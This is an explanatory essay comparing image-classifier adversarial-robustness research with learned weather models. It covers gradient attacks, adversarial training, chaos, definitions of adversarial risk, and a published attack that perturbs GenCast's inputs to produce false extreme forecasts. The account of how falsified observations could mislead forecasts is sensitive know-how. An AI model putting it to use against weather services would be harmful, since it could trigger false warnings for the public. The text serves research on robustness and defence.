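# What image-classifier robustness research does and does not tell us about learned weather models

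## Adversarial examples and learned weather models: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model's output badly wrong. Computer scientists have studied such inputs for more than a decade, mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that label pictures. A learned weather model is also a neural network, trained on past atmospheric states to predict the next one. Several weather services now run one every day alongside their older, physics-based models.

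*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) reports that no adversarial attack on an operational forecasting system has yet been observed, and that one would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. Apart from security, adversarial examples are useful for diagnosing a model, because they can expose a dependence of output on input that ordinary test data would never reveal.

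### Adversarial examples in image classification

The standard example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy took a network that labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the network's error, then shifted each pixel value by a tiny amount in that direction. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

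The calculation uses gradients, as training does. The network is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, the millions of adjustable numbers inside the network. A loss function L measures how far the output is from the right answer y. In training, a developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and instead uses the gradient with respect to x to change the input so that the loss increases.

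Every study sets a perturbation budget, a limit on the size and form of the alteration, because without one the attacker could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. If δ is the alteration, the most common budget for images is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning no pixel value may change by more than ε. A typical ε is 8 steps on the 256-step scale that computers use to store colour values. The budget is a proxy for the human judgement that any picture within it still shows a panda.

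How well the attacker can use the budget depends on access. With white-box access, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, and must either estimate gradients from many queries or build the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. White-box access is realistic for weather models. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025, *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*) assume it for their attack on Google's GenCast because developers of the leading models generally publish them. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national services, lets anyone download the parameters of a model in daily operation (*AIFS ENS v2*, 2026).

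The usual white-box method is projected gradient ascent. (Most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker climbs.) Starting from the clean input or a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(f(xₖ; θ), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current input xₖ. Taking its sign keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down, and α sets the size of the step. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. The panda example used one such step, with α equal to ε. Attackers now commonly take ten to a hundred steps, because the gradient changes as the input moves. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and moves the input in the direction that lowers the loss. With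 either version, a successful search finds a bad input, but not necessarily the worst one within the budget.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence: the developer trains the model on worst-case perturbed inputs as well as, or instead of, clean ones. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), gave it the form that most later work adopted, a min-max problem:

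min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The term inside the brackets is the loss after an attacker picks the alteration that raises it most. The developer picks the parameters that keep this loss low on average (E) over the training data. In practice, developers search for the worst alteration with projected gradient ascent, and a ten-step search takes about eleven gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. ECMWF's current ensemble model takes about a week to train on 32 graphics processors, so adversarial training with a ten-step search would take something like eleven weeks.

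The formula also relies on the assumption that the right answer y is the same for x + δ as for x. This assumption is harmless for pictures of pandas.

### How a learned weather model works

A learned weather model takes in the state of the atmosphere as numbers on a grid, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at various heights above each grid point. ECMWF's AIFS ENS v2 has grid points about 31 km apart, or roughly half a million over the globe. It describes the upper air with 68 fields: geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface), temperature and two wind components on 14 pressure levels, and humidity on 12. One state therefore holds some 36 million numbers, not counting the surface, soil and ocean-wave fields. The small colour pictures on which classifiers commonly work hold about 150,000.

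The network uses the current state and the one before it to compute the state one step later, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. AIFS steps forward by 6 hours and GenCast by 12. To forecast further ahead, the forecaster feeds the output back in as the next input, a process called a rollout. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that the model advances from one real analysis date to the next during training but has only its own predictions to work from in forecast mode. A 15-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 60 passes through the same network, and any error or alteration that remains after the first pass becomes part of the input to the second.

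The network forecasts from statistical regularities it has fitted in past weather, rather than by solving the equations of fluid motion as a physics-based model does. Once trained, it runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern physics-based models, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*.

The choice of training loss shapes the forecasts. ECMWF trains AIFS Single, the version that issues one forecast at a time, on mean squared error, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). This loss favors forecasts that average the possible outcomes. If a storm might pass either north or south of a city, the forecast with the lowest expected error is a weak storm smeared across both tracks. Chen and colleagues recount that evaluations of single-forecast models have found their forecasts too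 smooth and their predictions of extreme wind and rain too weak.

### Where the starting state comes from

Nobody measures the atmosphere on a regular grid. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data, by Imgrund and colleagues' account, and weather stations, buoys, balloons, ships and aircraft supply the rest, all of it at irregular places and times and with errors of its own. Data assimilation is the procedure that combines these observations with a short earlier forecast, the background, to produce the analysis, the best estimate of the current state. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes its method as four-dimensional variational assimilation, which fits observations spread over a window of time. In a simplified form without the time dimension, the analysis is the state x that minimises

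J(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + ½ (o − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (o − H(x))

Here b is the background and o the list of observations. H translates a state into what the instruments would have measured, for example the radiation that would reach a satellite. The first term penalises distance from the background and the second penalises distance from the observations. The matrices B and R set the relative weight of the two terms. R describes the expected size of the observation errors, and B does the same for errors in the background, which is a short earlier forecast. B also describes how background errors are correlated across places and variables, so that one pressure reading can correct the wind a hundred kilometres away. When the expected background error is small, an observation that differs from the background changes the analysis very little.

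The training data also come from an assimilation system. A reanalysis is a long run of past analyses that a weather centre produces with one fixed version of that system, and nearly all global learned models use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. ERA5 rests on the version of ECMWF's physics-based model that was operational in 2016, and developers generally train on about 40 years of it (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). ECMWF trained AIFS ENS v2 on the years 1979 to 2022, then added a short second round of training (fine-tuning) on more recent operational analyses. A learned weather model therefore imitates a physics-based system's estimate of the atmosphere, including any biases in that estimate.

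Those habits matter, as ECMWF found before upgrading its physics-based model in May 2026. It started several learned models from two months of analyses made with the new version and compared the results with forecasts started from the old analyses. The physics-based model's own forecasts improved with the upgrade. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, from Huawei and Nvidia, performed about the same with either set of analyses. GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS version of the time, which had all been fine-tuned, scored worse in the upper air with the new analyses, and GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to the exact analysis it starts from. The upper-air scores don't isolate that effect, because the reference ECMWF used to check the forecasts changed along with the inputs. Still,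 the fine-tuned models scored worse on inputs that nobody had tampered with and that came from a better forecasting system.

### Chaos and ensembles

The atmosphere is chaotic: two states that start almost alike drift apart until they have no more in common than the weather of two unrelated days in the same season. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast. If δ₀ is a very small initial difference and δ(t) the difference after time t, then on average

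|δ(t)| ≈ |δ₀| · exp(λt)

A system has as many Lyapunov exponents as it has independent directions in which its state can vary. Almost any small difference between two states has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so the largest exponent, λ, soon dominates the difference's growth. A positive λ usually indicates chaos. λ is easier to picture as an error-doubling time, ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ.

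Suppose that errors double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. A temperature error of 0.1 °C in the analysis then grows to 0.2 °C after two days, 0.4 °C after four and 3.2 °C after ten. Halving the initial error to 0.05 °C, through better observations, delays the 3.2 °C error only until day twelve, and each further halving adds only two more days.

The formula is an idealisation that describes infinitely small differences over infinitely long times. Real errors stop growing once the two forecasts have become unrelated, and no single rate fits errors of all sizes because the smallest ones grow faster at first (the butterfly effect). Even with these corrections, a perfect model of the atmosphere would amplify small changes to its input, and this is the point that matters for the comparison with images.

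Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same period whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is. In a physics-based ensemble, each member starts from a slightly different analysis and uses slightly different settings for processes too small for the grid. Some learned ensembles can produce different members from the same starting state. GenCast starts each step from random noise and refines it into a plausible next state, while AIFS ENS adds random numbers inside the network. ECMWF put the first version of AIFS ENS, with 51 members, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The model's training loss derives from the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards an ensemble for being close to what happened and for having spread that matches the uncertainty, so blurring the forecasts no longer improves the score.

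### Models in operational use in late 2026

ECMWF was early to adopt a learned weather model, making AIFS Single operational alongside its physics-based model on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). It upgraded both AIFS versions on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026), and the ensemble version runs four times a day. Snell (2026) reported in *AIFS-SUBS* on 4 December that a version that forecasts six weeks ahead is still experimental.

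The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched a suite of models on 17 December 2025, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). NOAA lists three: AIGFS, which makes a single forecast; AIGEFS, a 31-member ensemble; and HGEFS, a 62-member hybrid.

Germany's weather service, the Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), launched its learned weather model AICON on 2 March 2026. According to DWD's announcement, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes* (2026), AICON was trained on 15 years of the service's own global analyses, at 13 km resolution and three-hour intervals. This makes it an exception to the usual practice of training on ERA5. DWD's physics-based model stays in service, and Berg (2026), in *How scientists measure the atmosphere*, reports that meteorologists check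 and compare the output of both kinds of model.

Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) instead runs a hybrid in which a physics-based model produces the forecast while a learned model, GEML, gently steers its large-scale patterns. Storms and heavy rain develop according to the physical equations. GEML is derived from GraphCast, and the department says that GEML alone forecasts too few variables for operational needs and smooths out fine detail. In Britain, the Met Office is still working to bring its model FastNet into operational use, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction*.

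All of these services still run a physics-based model. The learned models all start from an analysis, but that may change. ECMWF has a prototype running in real time that forecasts directly from observations.

### The findings from vision, and what may break the comparison

Research on image classifiers has produced a handful of findings that a forecaster might be tempted to adopt wholesale:

- Training a classifier to resist adversarial examples often lowers its accuracy on ordinary images.
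- Classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns in the input that predict the answer on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- A classifier can look robust merely because its gradients mislead the attack, a condition known as gradient masking.
- Most published defences have failed once someone tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence.
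- A classifier can also show excessive invariance, a failure to change its output when the correct answer has changed.

All of these come from classification, where the output is a label that is either right or wrong, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the input across the boundary between two labels. A forecast consists of continuous quantities and is always somewhat wrong, so someone has to decide how many degrees or metres per second of extra error count as "badly wrong", over what region and at what lead time. The measured success rate will depend on that decision. Weather warnings do introduce a boundary, since a service issues one when the forecast wind exceeds a threshold, but the service applies that threshold after the model has run.

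Chaos is the more serious obstacle. The min-max formula can hold y fixed because the panda remains a panda under any change within the budget. In the atmosphere, however, a small change may alter the correct forecast for next week. A model's large response to a small change could therefore be an error or an accurate forecast, and we cannot tell which from the size of the response alone. A model that ignored all small changes would not be good either, because it would no longer imitate the atmosphere.

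The inputs also differ. An attacker can change any pixel independently of its neighbours and still have a valid image file. In the atmosphere, physical balances tie wind to pressure and temperature to the height of pressure surfaces, so most arbitrary changes to a gridded state describe air that could not exist for long. A learned model will still accept such a state, because nothing explicitly binds it to physical laws. An outsider who can falsify observations but cannot alter the analysis directly has to work through data assimilation, which weighs each reading against the background and the other observations and spreads its influence according to B. A budget that limits each number separately, such as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, reflects neither the physical balances nor the effects of assimilation.

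## What robustness means when the correct forecast also changes

Adversarial training and most attacks on image classifiers rely on the assumption that a small alteration to a picture leaves its correct label unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write this assumption as O(x + δ) = O(x) for every alteration δ within the perturbation budget, where O is an oracle that gives the true label of any picture x. In practice, the oracle is a panel of people.

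For weather, the oracle is the true flow map Φ, which takes the atmosphere's current state to its state at a later time. Φ(x + δ) generally differs from Φ(x), and the difference grows with lead time. Suppose again that errors double every two days, and that a forecaster treats two temperature forecasts as the same if they are within 1 K of each other. The correct forecast then counts as unchanged on day two if the starting temperature changes by less than 0.5 K, on day six if it changes by less than 0.125 K, and on day ten only if it changes by less than about 0.03 K. With a budget of 0.1 K, the assumption from vision that the correct answer stays the same holds for about six and a half days and fails after that.

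### Three definitions of adversarial risk

Researchers have used "adversarial risk" for at least three different quantities. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted them by the standard each one applies to the classifier's answer. Write h(x) for that answer, c(x) for the true label and x′ for the altered input. The risk is the probability that, for an input drawn at random, some x′ within the budget meets the condition:

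- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer changes, whether or not it was right to begin with.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the true label of the original input. Adversarial training uses this version.
- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer is wrong for the altered input itself.

If the classifier labels the original correctly and the alteration preserves the true label, then h(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same label and the three definitions agree, as in the panda example. If the true label can change within the budget, the definitions can differ. A classifier that is always right has zero error-region risk at any budget, because no alteration can make it wrong. It can still score badly on the other two definitions, since its answer changes whenever the true label does.

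*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "constant in the ball" for the corrupted-instance version and "exact in the ball" for the error-region version, where the ball is the set of inputs within the budget. In an extreme example from the paper, the input is a string of bits, and the true label is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping a bit in any of those positions changes the label, so with a budget of one bit, the true function has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1, the worst possible score, when judged against itself.

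The choice of definition also determines what a developer rewards. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), if an adversary can change the input without limit, a constant function has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk, while the true function has the lowest exact-in-the-ball risk. In forecasting, a constant function is like issuing the seasonal average every day, a forecast that falsified observations can't change but that nobody needs.

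A poor model can also look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only when every bit on a list is 1, and calculated how many bits an attacker must flip on average. Suppose the learned rule lists 40 bits and the true rule lists 4. An attacker must then flip about 20 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer, but at most 5 to reach an input that the learned rule gets wrong. Anyone who measured only prediction change would overestimate the rule's robustness by a factor of at least four.

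### Splitting the error of a forecast

Diochnos and colleagues note that their definitions extend to any loss function, so they apply to forecasts as well. Let f be the learned weather model, run out to some chosen lead time. Prediction change becomes the size of f(x + δ) − f(x), the corrupted-instance measure becomes the size of f(x + δ) − Φ(x), and the error-region measure becomes the size of f(x + δ) − Φ(x + δ). Adding and subtracting Φ(x + δ) connects the last two:

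f(x + δ) − Φ(x) = [f(x + δ) − Φ(x + δ)] + [Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)]

The first bracket is the model's error in forecasting how the atmosphere would evolve from x + δ. The second bracket is the atmosphere's own response to the change, which a perfect model would reproduce in full. Image-classification researchers assume the second bracket is zero, so they can usually ignore the distinction.

An attacker who falsifies observations moves the analysis to x + δ while the real atmosphere stays at x. Imgrund and colleagues consider this threat. The weather that arrives is Φ(x), so the harm depends on the whole sum, and people who evacuate for a storm that never comes are harmed equally whichever bracket is larger. The forecasting service still needs to know which is larger, because a better model can shrink only the first bracket. Reducing the second requires better protection of the observations or an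 assimilation system that gives false readings less weight.

Suppose that falsified readings make the analysis 0.1 K too warm at some location. At the same doubling rate, the error in a perfect model reaches 0.8 K on day six. Suppose the learned model's day-six forecast would have been exactly right without the tampering but is 2.0 K too warm with it. Chaos accounts for 0.8 K of this error, and the remaining 1.2 K is the learned model's excess. The bracketed terms are signed, so we can subtract the sizes of the errors only because both are warm. If the learned model's forecast had been 2.0 K too cold, its own contribution would have been −2.8 K.

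A real model also makes errors without any tampering, and the first bracket includes them. To isolate the effect of the perturbation, an evaluator has to subtract the forecast error on the untampered input, f(x) − Φ(x).

The same 0.1 K warming could also be real. The table compares three models given the same analysis, 0.1 K warmer than before, whose day-six forecasts change in different ways.

| Change in the day-six forecast | Error if the readings are false and the air is at x | Error if the air really is 0.1 K warmer, at x + δ |
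|---|---|---|
| 0.0 K (no response) | 0.0 K | 0.8 K too cold |
| 0.8 K (perfect model) | 0.8 K too warm | 0.0 K |
| 2.0 K (overreaction) | 2.0 K too warm | 1.2 K too warm |

A change in a weather model's input can come from forged data or from a real change in the atmosphere. No model can do well in both cases, because it receives the same input in each. A model that ignores the change is the safest against a forger but misses a real difference in the weather. "Robust" therefore has no fixed meaning for a forecast until we specify whether the atmosphere changed along with the data.

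Weather-control research studies changes meant to be made to the atmosphere itself. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast to look for small changes in temperature and wind that would weaken extreme rain if someone could make them in the real atmosphere. The goal here is the second bracket, the change in the real weather. The first bracket is the risk, because a reduction in rain that occurs only in the model would not prevent a flood.

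### Attack success without a decision boundary

Regression predicts continuous quantities, so it has no boundary between labels. It therefore has no margin, which is the distance to that boundary and determines how much an attacker must change the input. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, observe that regression also has no formal definition of an adversarial attack. They use the input that produces the largest loss within a set limit on the change. One of their networks estimates people's ages from photographs, with a typical error of about 8.7 years. A one-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range raised the error to 10.8 years. Whether that increase counts as a successful attack is a matter of judgment. A person's true age stays the same when the pixels change, but the correct weather forecast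 can change with the input, so weather forecasting lacks both a margin and a fixed correct answer.

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, faced the second problem directly. Defences that come with a mathematical proof usually guarantee that a classifier's answer will not change at all within the budget. Nguyen and Raff saw no obvious way to adapt these to regression, where some change in output is correct. Ideally, they argue, training should penalise a model only when its output changes more than the true function's would:

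|f(x) − f(x + δ)| > |f*(x) − f*(x + δ)|

Here f* is the true function, the counterpart of Φ. Since they did not know f*, they estimated the allowable change from the training data, as the difference between an example's answer and that of its nearest neighbour. On a set of Boston house prices, a ten-step attack raised the typical error of an undefended network from about $3,800 to $7,000, and that of a network trained with their penalty from about $3,800 to $5,000. The penalty gave the lowest error under attack on five of six data sets, beating a method that penalises all sensitivity, so allowing for legitimate change seems to have helped. However, they scored every attack against the original answer, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this assumes the perturbation has not meaningfully changed the true answer.

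The nearest-neighbour estimate would not work well for global weather. Even the two most similar states in 40 years of reanalysis differ by far more than a typical analysis error, so a limit based on them would permit almost any response to a small perturbation.

A warning threshold can serve as the missing boundary, but it complicates the evaluation. Suppose a service issues a heat warning when the forecast for day six reaches 35 °C, and the attack raises the forecast by the same amounts as in the example, 0.8 K in a perfect model and 2.0 K in the learned one. If the untampered forecast is 32 °C, the attack triggers no warning in either model. At 33.5 °C, it triggers a false warning only in the learned model (35.5 °C against 34.3 °C). At 34.5 °C, it triggers one in both. An evaluator who counted false warnings from the learned model would record two successes in three attempts, though one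 would also have worked against a perfect model. The count also depends heavily on how many of the chosen days were already close to the threshold.

Thresholds also hide the size of the effect. Ueyama and colleagues counted a success wherever forecast rain dropped from above a threshold for extreme rain to below it. At its weakest setting, their method cut the forecast rain in the target region by 31% and still succeeded at 78% of the grid points. A much stronger setting cut it by 80%, and a version of Imgrund and colleagues' attack that they adapted for comparison cut it by 95%, but both had a success rate of 100%.

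Another option, used in *Forecasting Fails* (2025), is to choose a false forecast in advance and measure how close the model's forecast comes to it. In one test the target was the weather 120 hours ahead, and an attack with no size limit moved the model's forecast closer to that target than to the actual weather at 24 hours. This method avoids an arbitrary warning level, but someone must still decide how close the forecast has to come for the attack to count as a success.

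### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers, like the model in the table that did not respond at all, can fail to respond to changes that matter. They built a network that runs backwards as well as forwards, so that every picture corresponds to exactly one list of internal numbers. The first 1,000 numbers were the scores for the 1,000 possible labels, and the classifier did not use the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture but received exactly the scores of the first. A gradient-based search found the same failure in a standard network. The researchers attribute this failure to the usual training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding enough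 evidence to name the object but not for using all the evidence.

Those pictures could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues found excessive invariance within an ordinary perturbation budget, and found that defences made it worse. They used handwritten digits and let each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them edited digits by hand until they looked like different digits, and at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 88% of the edited images. The team then tested a defended network that was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. It agreed with the judges on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The proof was correct, but it defined accuracy by the original labels, even for images that people now saw as a different digit.

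Similarly, networks adversarially trained against larger perturbation budgets agreed less often with people on pictures whose true label had changed. These budgets were large, and the task was very simple. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off for photographs, but say it is not yet apparent because nobody can train sufficiently robust networks.

Sensitivity and invariance are separate properties, not opposite ends of one scale. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows this with a linear model, which multiplies its input by a matrix A. Sensitivity depends on A's largest singular value, which is the most that A stretches any input direction. Invariance depends on the smallest singular value, which is the least that A stretches any direction, and on any directions that A removes entirely. In general, knowing one of these values is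 little help in predicting the other.

The same argument applies to forecasts. For a small δ, the learned model's response is approximately Aδ and the atmosphere's is approximately Mδ, where A and M are the linear approximations to the learned model and to Φ around x. The error in the response is therefore approximately (A − M)δ. A model can overreact to a change in one place and underreact to a change in another, so making A small everywhere reduces the overreaction but worsens the underreaction. Adversarial training that holds the target at Φ(x) would tend to shrink A in this way. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports that some existing learned models damp noise added to their input, while others amplify it.

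### Finding a stand-in for the true flow map

The error-region definition is the right one for judging a weather model but also the hardest to apply. The atmosphere runs only once, from x, so nobody can observe Φ(x + δ), and we know x itself only through the analysis.

More training data would not necessarily help. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this with a small example in which two input bits always agree in the data and the true label copies one of them. No sample can reveal which one. An attacker can expose a wrong guess by flipping one of the bits, and any learner's risk is at least one half under at least one of the two possible rules. Weather data contain many such pairs. Away from the tropics, large-scale winds and pressure patterns vary together in nearly every past state, so past data contain little evidence of what the air would do if only one of them changed.

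The obvious substitute is a physics-based model, P. Running both models from both starting states gives an estimate of the excess response:

[f(x + δ) − f(x)] − [P(x + δ) − P(x)]

Comparing responses is safer than comparing the forecasts themselves, because any bias that P has equally in both runs cancels out, leaving only P's error in predicting the effect of δ. That error may be small for broad wind patterns and large for thunderstorms, which P represents only crudely.

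Ueyama and colleagues regard a physics-based check as the more rigorous test for their rain-reducing perturbations, but did not carry one out. Such a check is difficult because physics-based models need starting states in which wind, pressure and temperature are in balance, and a perturbation that lacks this balance may die away soon after the run begins. Learned and physics-based systems also prepare their inputs differently. An attack that searched for the largest excess response, instead of the largest change in f, would also be slow, because it would have to run the physics-based model at every step.

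They relied on indirect evidence instead. The adapted attack removed nearly all the rain in the target region within 12 hours, in some cases without any increase nearby, whereas their own method moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas. The attack also made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mostly lower down. Twelve hours leaves little time for chaotic growth, so the first bracket probably accounts for much of the attack's effect. Another test measured how far GenCast's internal activity strayed from normal, but it is less persuasive because it assesses plausibility using the same model whose reliability is in question.

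Checking the first model's response against a second learned model takes less computation. When Ueyama and colleagues gave GraphCast the perturbations that the attack had found for GenCast, forecast rainfall decreased in their Indian and Brazilian cases but not sufficiently in the Japanese one, though three cases are too few to settle much.

Better evidence comes from reversing the attacker's calculation, changing the starting state to make the forecast more accurate. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, report that starting states optimised this way cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. The same states cut Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21%, so much of the apparent correction to the starting weather was compensating for GraphCast's own faults.

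In their new experiment, Vonich and Hakim kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and otherwise adjusted GraphCast's parameters. Over 36 start dates, GraphCast's improvement from the altered starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. The requirement that both models improve had filtered out many of the changes that suited only GraphCast. It cannot detect a fault that both models share, and they may well have the same biases because both learned from ERA5.

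## Which perturbations are allowed: physical constraints and the attacks tried so far

An attack can be scored by comparing the model with the true flow map at x + δ, but we still have to decide which perturbations δ to allow. Image research mainly uses two limits as proxies for human perception. The usual one, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, caps the change to each pixel, while the main alternative, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, caps the square root of the summed squared changes.

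Nobody inspects 36 million numbers by eye, but forecasters know that every analysis is slightly wrong, and roughly by how much. A perturbation budget for weather models can therefore allow any change that could pass for an ordinary analysis error. This gives a weaker guarantee than an image budget does, because the change is hard to spot but may still alter the correct forecast.

### Measuring an alteration against background error

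The matrix B from data assimilation already contains suitable statistics. Its diagonal gives the expected squared error of each number in the background, and the other entries describe how those errors vary together. Measured against B, the size of an alteration is

s = δᵀ B⁻¹ δ

Apart from a factor of ½, this is the penalty that assimilation puts on departures from the background.

Take the temperatures at two neighbouring grid points. Suppose each background value has a typical error of 1 K and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, because a forecast that is too warm in one place is usually too warm next door. B then has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and for an alteration δ = (a, b) the formula becomes

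s = (a² + b² − 1.8ab) / 0.19

Warming both points by 1 K gives s ≈ 1.05, while warming one and cooling the other by 1 K gives s = 20. Both alterations are the same size under a box or ball constraint. If background errors follow a normal distribution, about 59% of them have an s at least as large as the first alteration's, and about one in 22,000 has an s at least as large as the second's.

An attacker can search within such a budget by writing δ = B^½ z and limiting the length of z, since s then equals zᵀz and every candidate perturbation follows the correlations in B. For a full global state, B would have more than 10¹⁵ entries, so weather centres represent it as a sequence of simpler operations and never write out the full matrix.

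A budget based on B is too generous wherever there are good observations, because B describes errors in the background and the analysis is more accurate than the background in those places. A limit on the total s can also miss a large change in a single direction. For a state of 5 million values, natural error has an s of about 5 million, give or take some 3,000. A perturbation of ten standard deviations in one direction adds only about 100 to s, which is too little to notice, even though an error of that kind would essentially never occur by chance. A sensible budget has to limit individual directions or regions as well as the sum.

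### Physical balance

Errors also vary together across different quantities, because physics ties the quantities to one another. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow nearly along the lines of equal pressure, with the force from the pressure difference on one side and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation on the other. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. On a pressure surface it gives

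wind speed ≈ (g / f₀) × (height difference / distance)

where g is gravity and f₀, the Coriolis parameter, is about 0.0001 per second at 45° latitude. If an attacker raises the height of a pressure surface by 10 m relative to a point 500 km away, the balanced wind between them changes by about 2 m/s. Someone who alters the height and leaves the wind alone has described air that is out of balance.

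The real atmosphere corrects such an imbalance within hours by producing gravity waves that carry the surplus away. For a small, isolated bump in the height field, most of the bump disappears and the wind hardly changes. A correct forecast should therefore barely change, and a learned model that keeps the bump for days is making an error of its own.

Hydrostatic balance links temperature to height in a similar way. Air expands as it warms, so warming the whole layer between the 1000 and 500 hPa pressure surfaces by 1 K thickens it by about 20 m. Assimilation systems build both balances into B. Geostrophic balance weakens towards the equator, where f₀ falls to zero, so B ties wind to pressure less closely there.

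### On and off the manifold

David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele drew a related distinction for images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2019), between adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold and those that leave it. Almost none of the possible arrays of pixel values look like photographs, and those that do are often pictured as a thin curved surface, the data manifold, within the space of all arrays. The researchers knew this surface exactly for one set of artificial letters, because they had generated every letter from a few settings such as font and slant, and they approximated it for real images with generative networks. Ordinary attacks, which can change each pixel separately, tended to leave the manifold. When the researchers searched only along it, they still found adversarial examples. Classifiers that made more errors on ordinary test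 images were also more vulnerable to these on-manifold examples, which were in effect ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search.

Balanced atmospheric states form an approximate surface of this kind, which meteorologists call the slow manifold. An unbalanced alteration moves the state off this surface, where the learned model has no training data. Ueyama and colleagues make a similar distinction in their work on weakening rain. They want alterations that resemble natural variations of the atmosphere rather than exploit artefacts of the model, and they use GenCast to generate them. Their search therefore follows the manifold GenCast has learned, which may not match the real one.

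Stutz and colleagues could alter an image without changing its true label by moving along the manifold for a single class, from one letter "a" to another. Weather has no such classes, and each point on the atmospheric manifold is a different state with its own correct forecast. An alteration that stays on the manifold is therefore believable, but the original forecast is not necessarily right for the altered state.

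### The attack on GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues based the limit on perturbation size in their GenCast attacks on background error, but used only part of the information in the background-error covariance matrix, B. They used ERA5 data for 2022 on a one-degree grid of 65,160 points, where one state holds more than 5 million values. They drew 100 locations at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date. They then altered GenCast's two input states to push the forecast for that place two days (four model steps) ahead towards extreme wind, heat or rain. They took the median change across a five-member ensemble.

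GenCast refines random noise in 40 stages at every forecast step, and computing gradients through all of them would be too computationally demanding. The team's approximation uses two stages per forecast step, one at a high noise level and one at a low one. They compared it with two existing attacks that use a single noise level: AdvDM, made for image generators, and DP-Attacker, made for models that control robots. They also tested how much of the attack's effect remained without the new approximation, or without two refinements to the search (momentum and a shrinking step size).

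Finally, they calculated how often a forecasting centre would detect the smallest alteration that produced an extreme forecast if it used a chi-square test, which checks whether the overall variance of the errors is too high. They gave the test the exact normal variance, an unrealistic advantage that makes detection easier.

| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change at the largest budget | 30.7 m/s | 24.6 °C | 221 mm in 12 hours |
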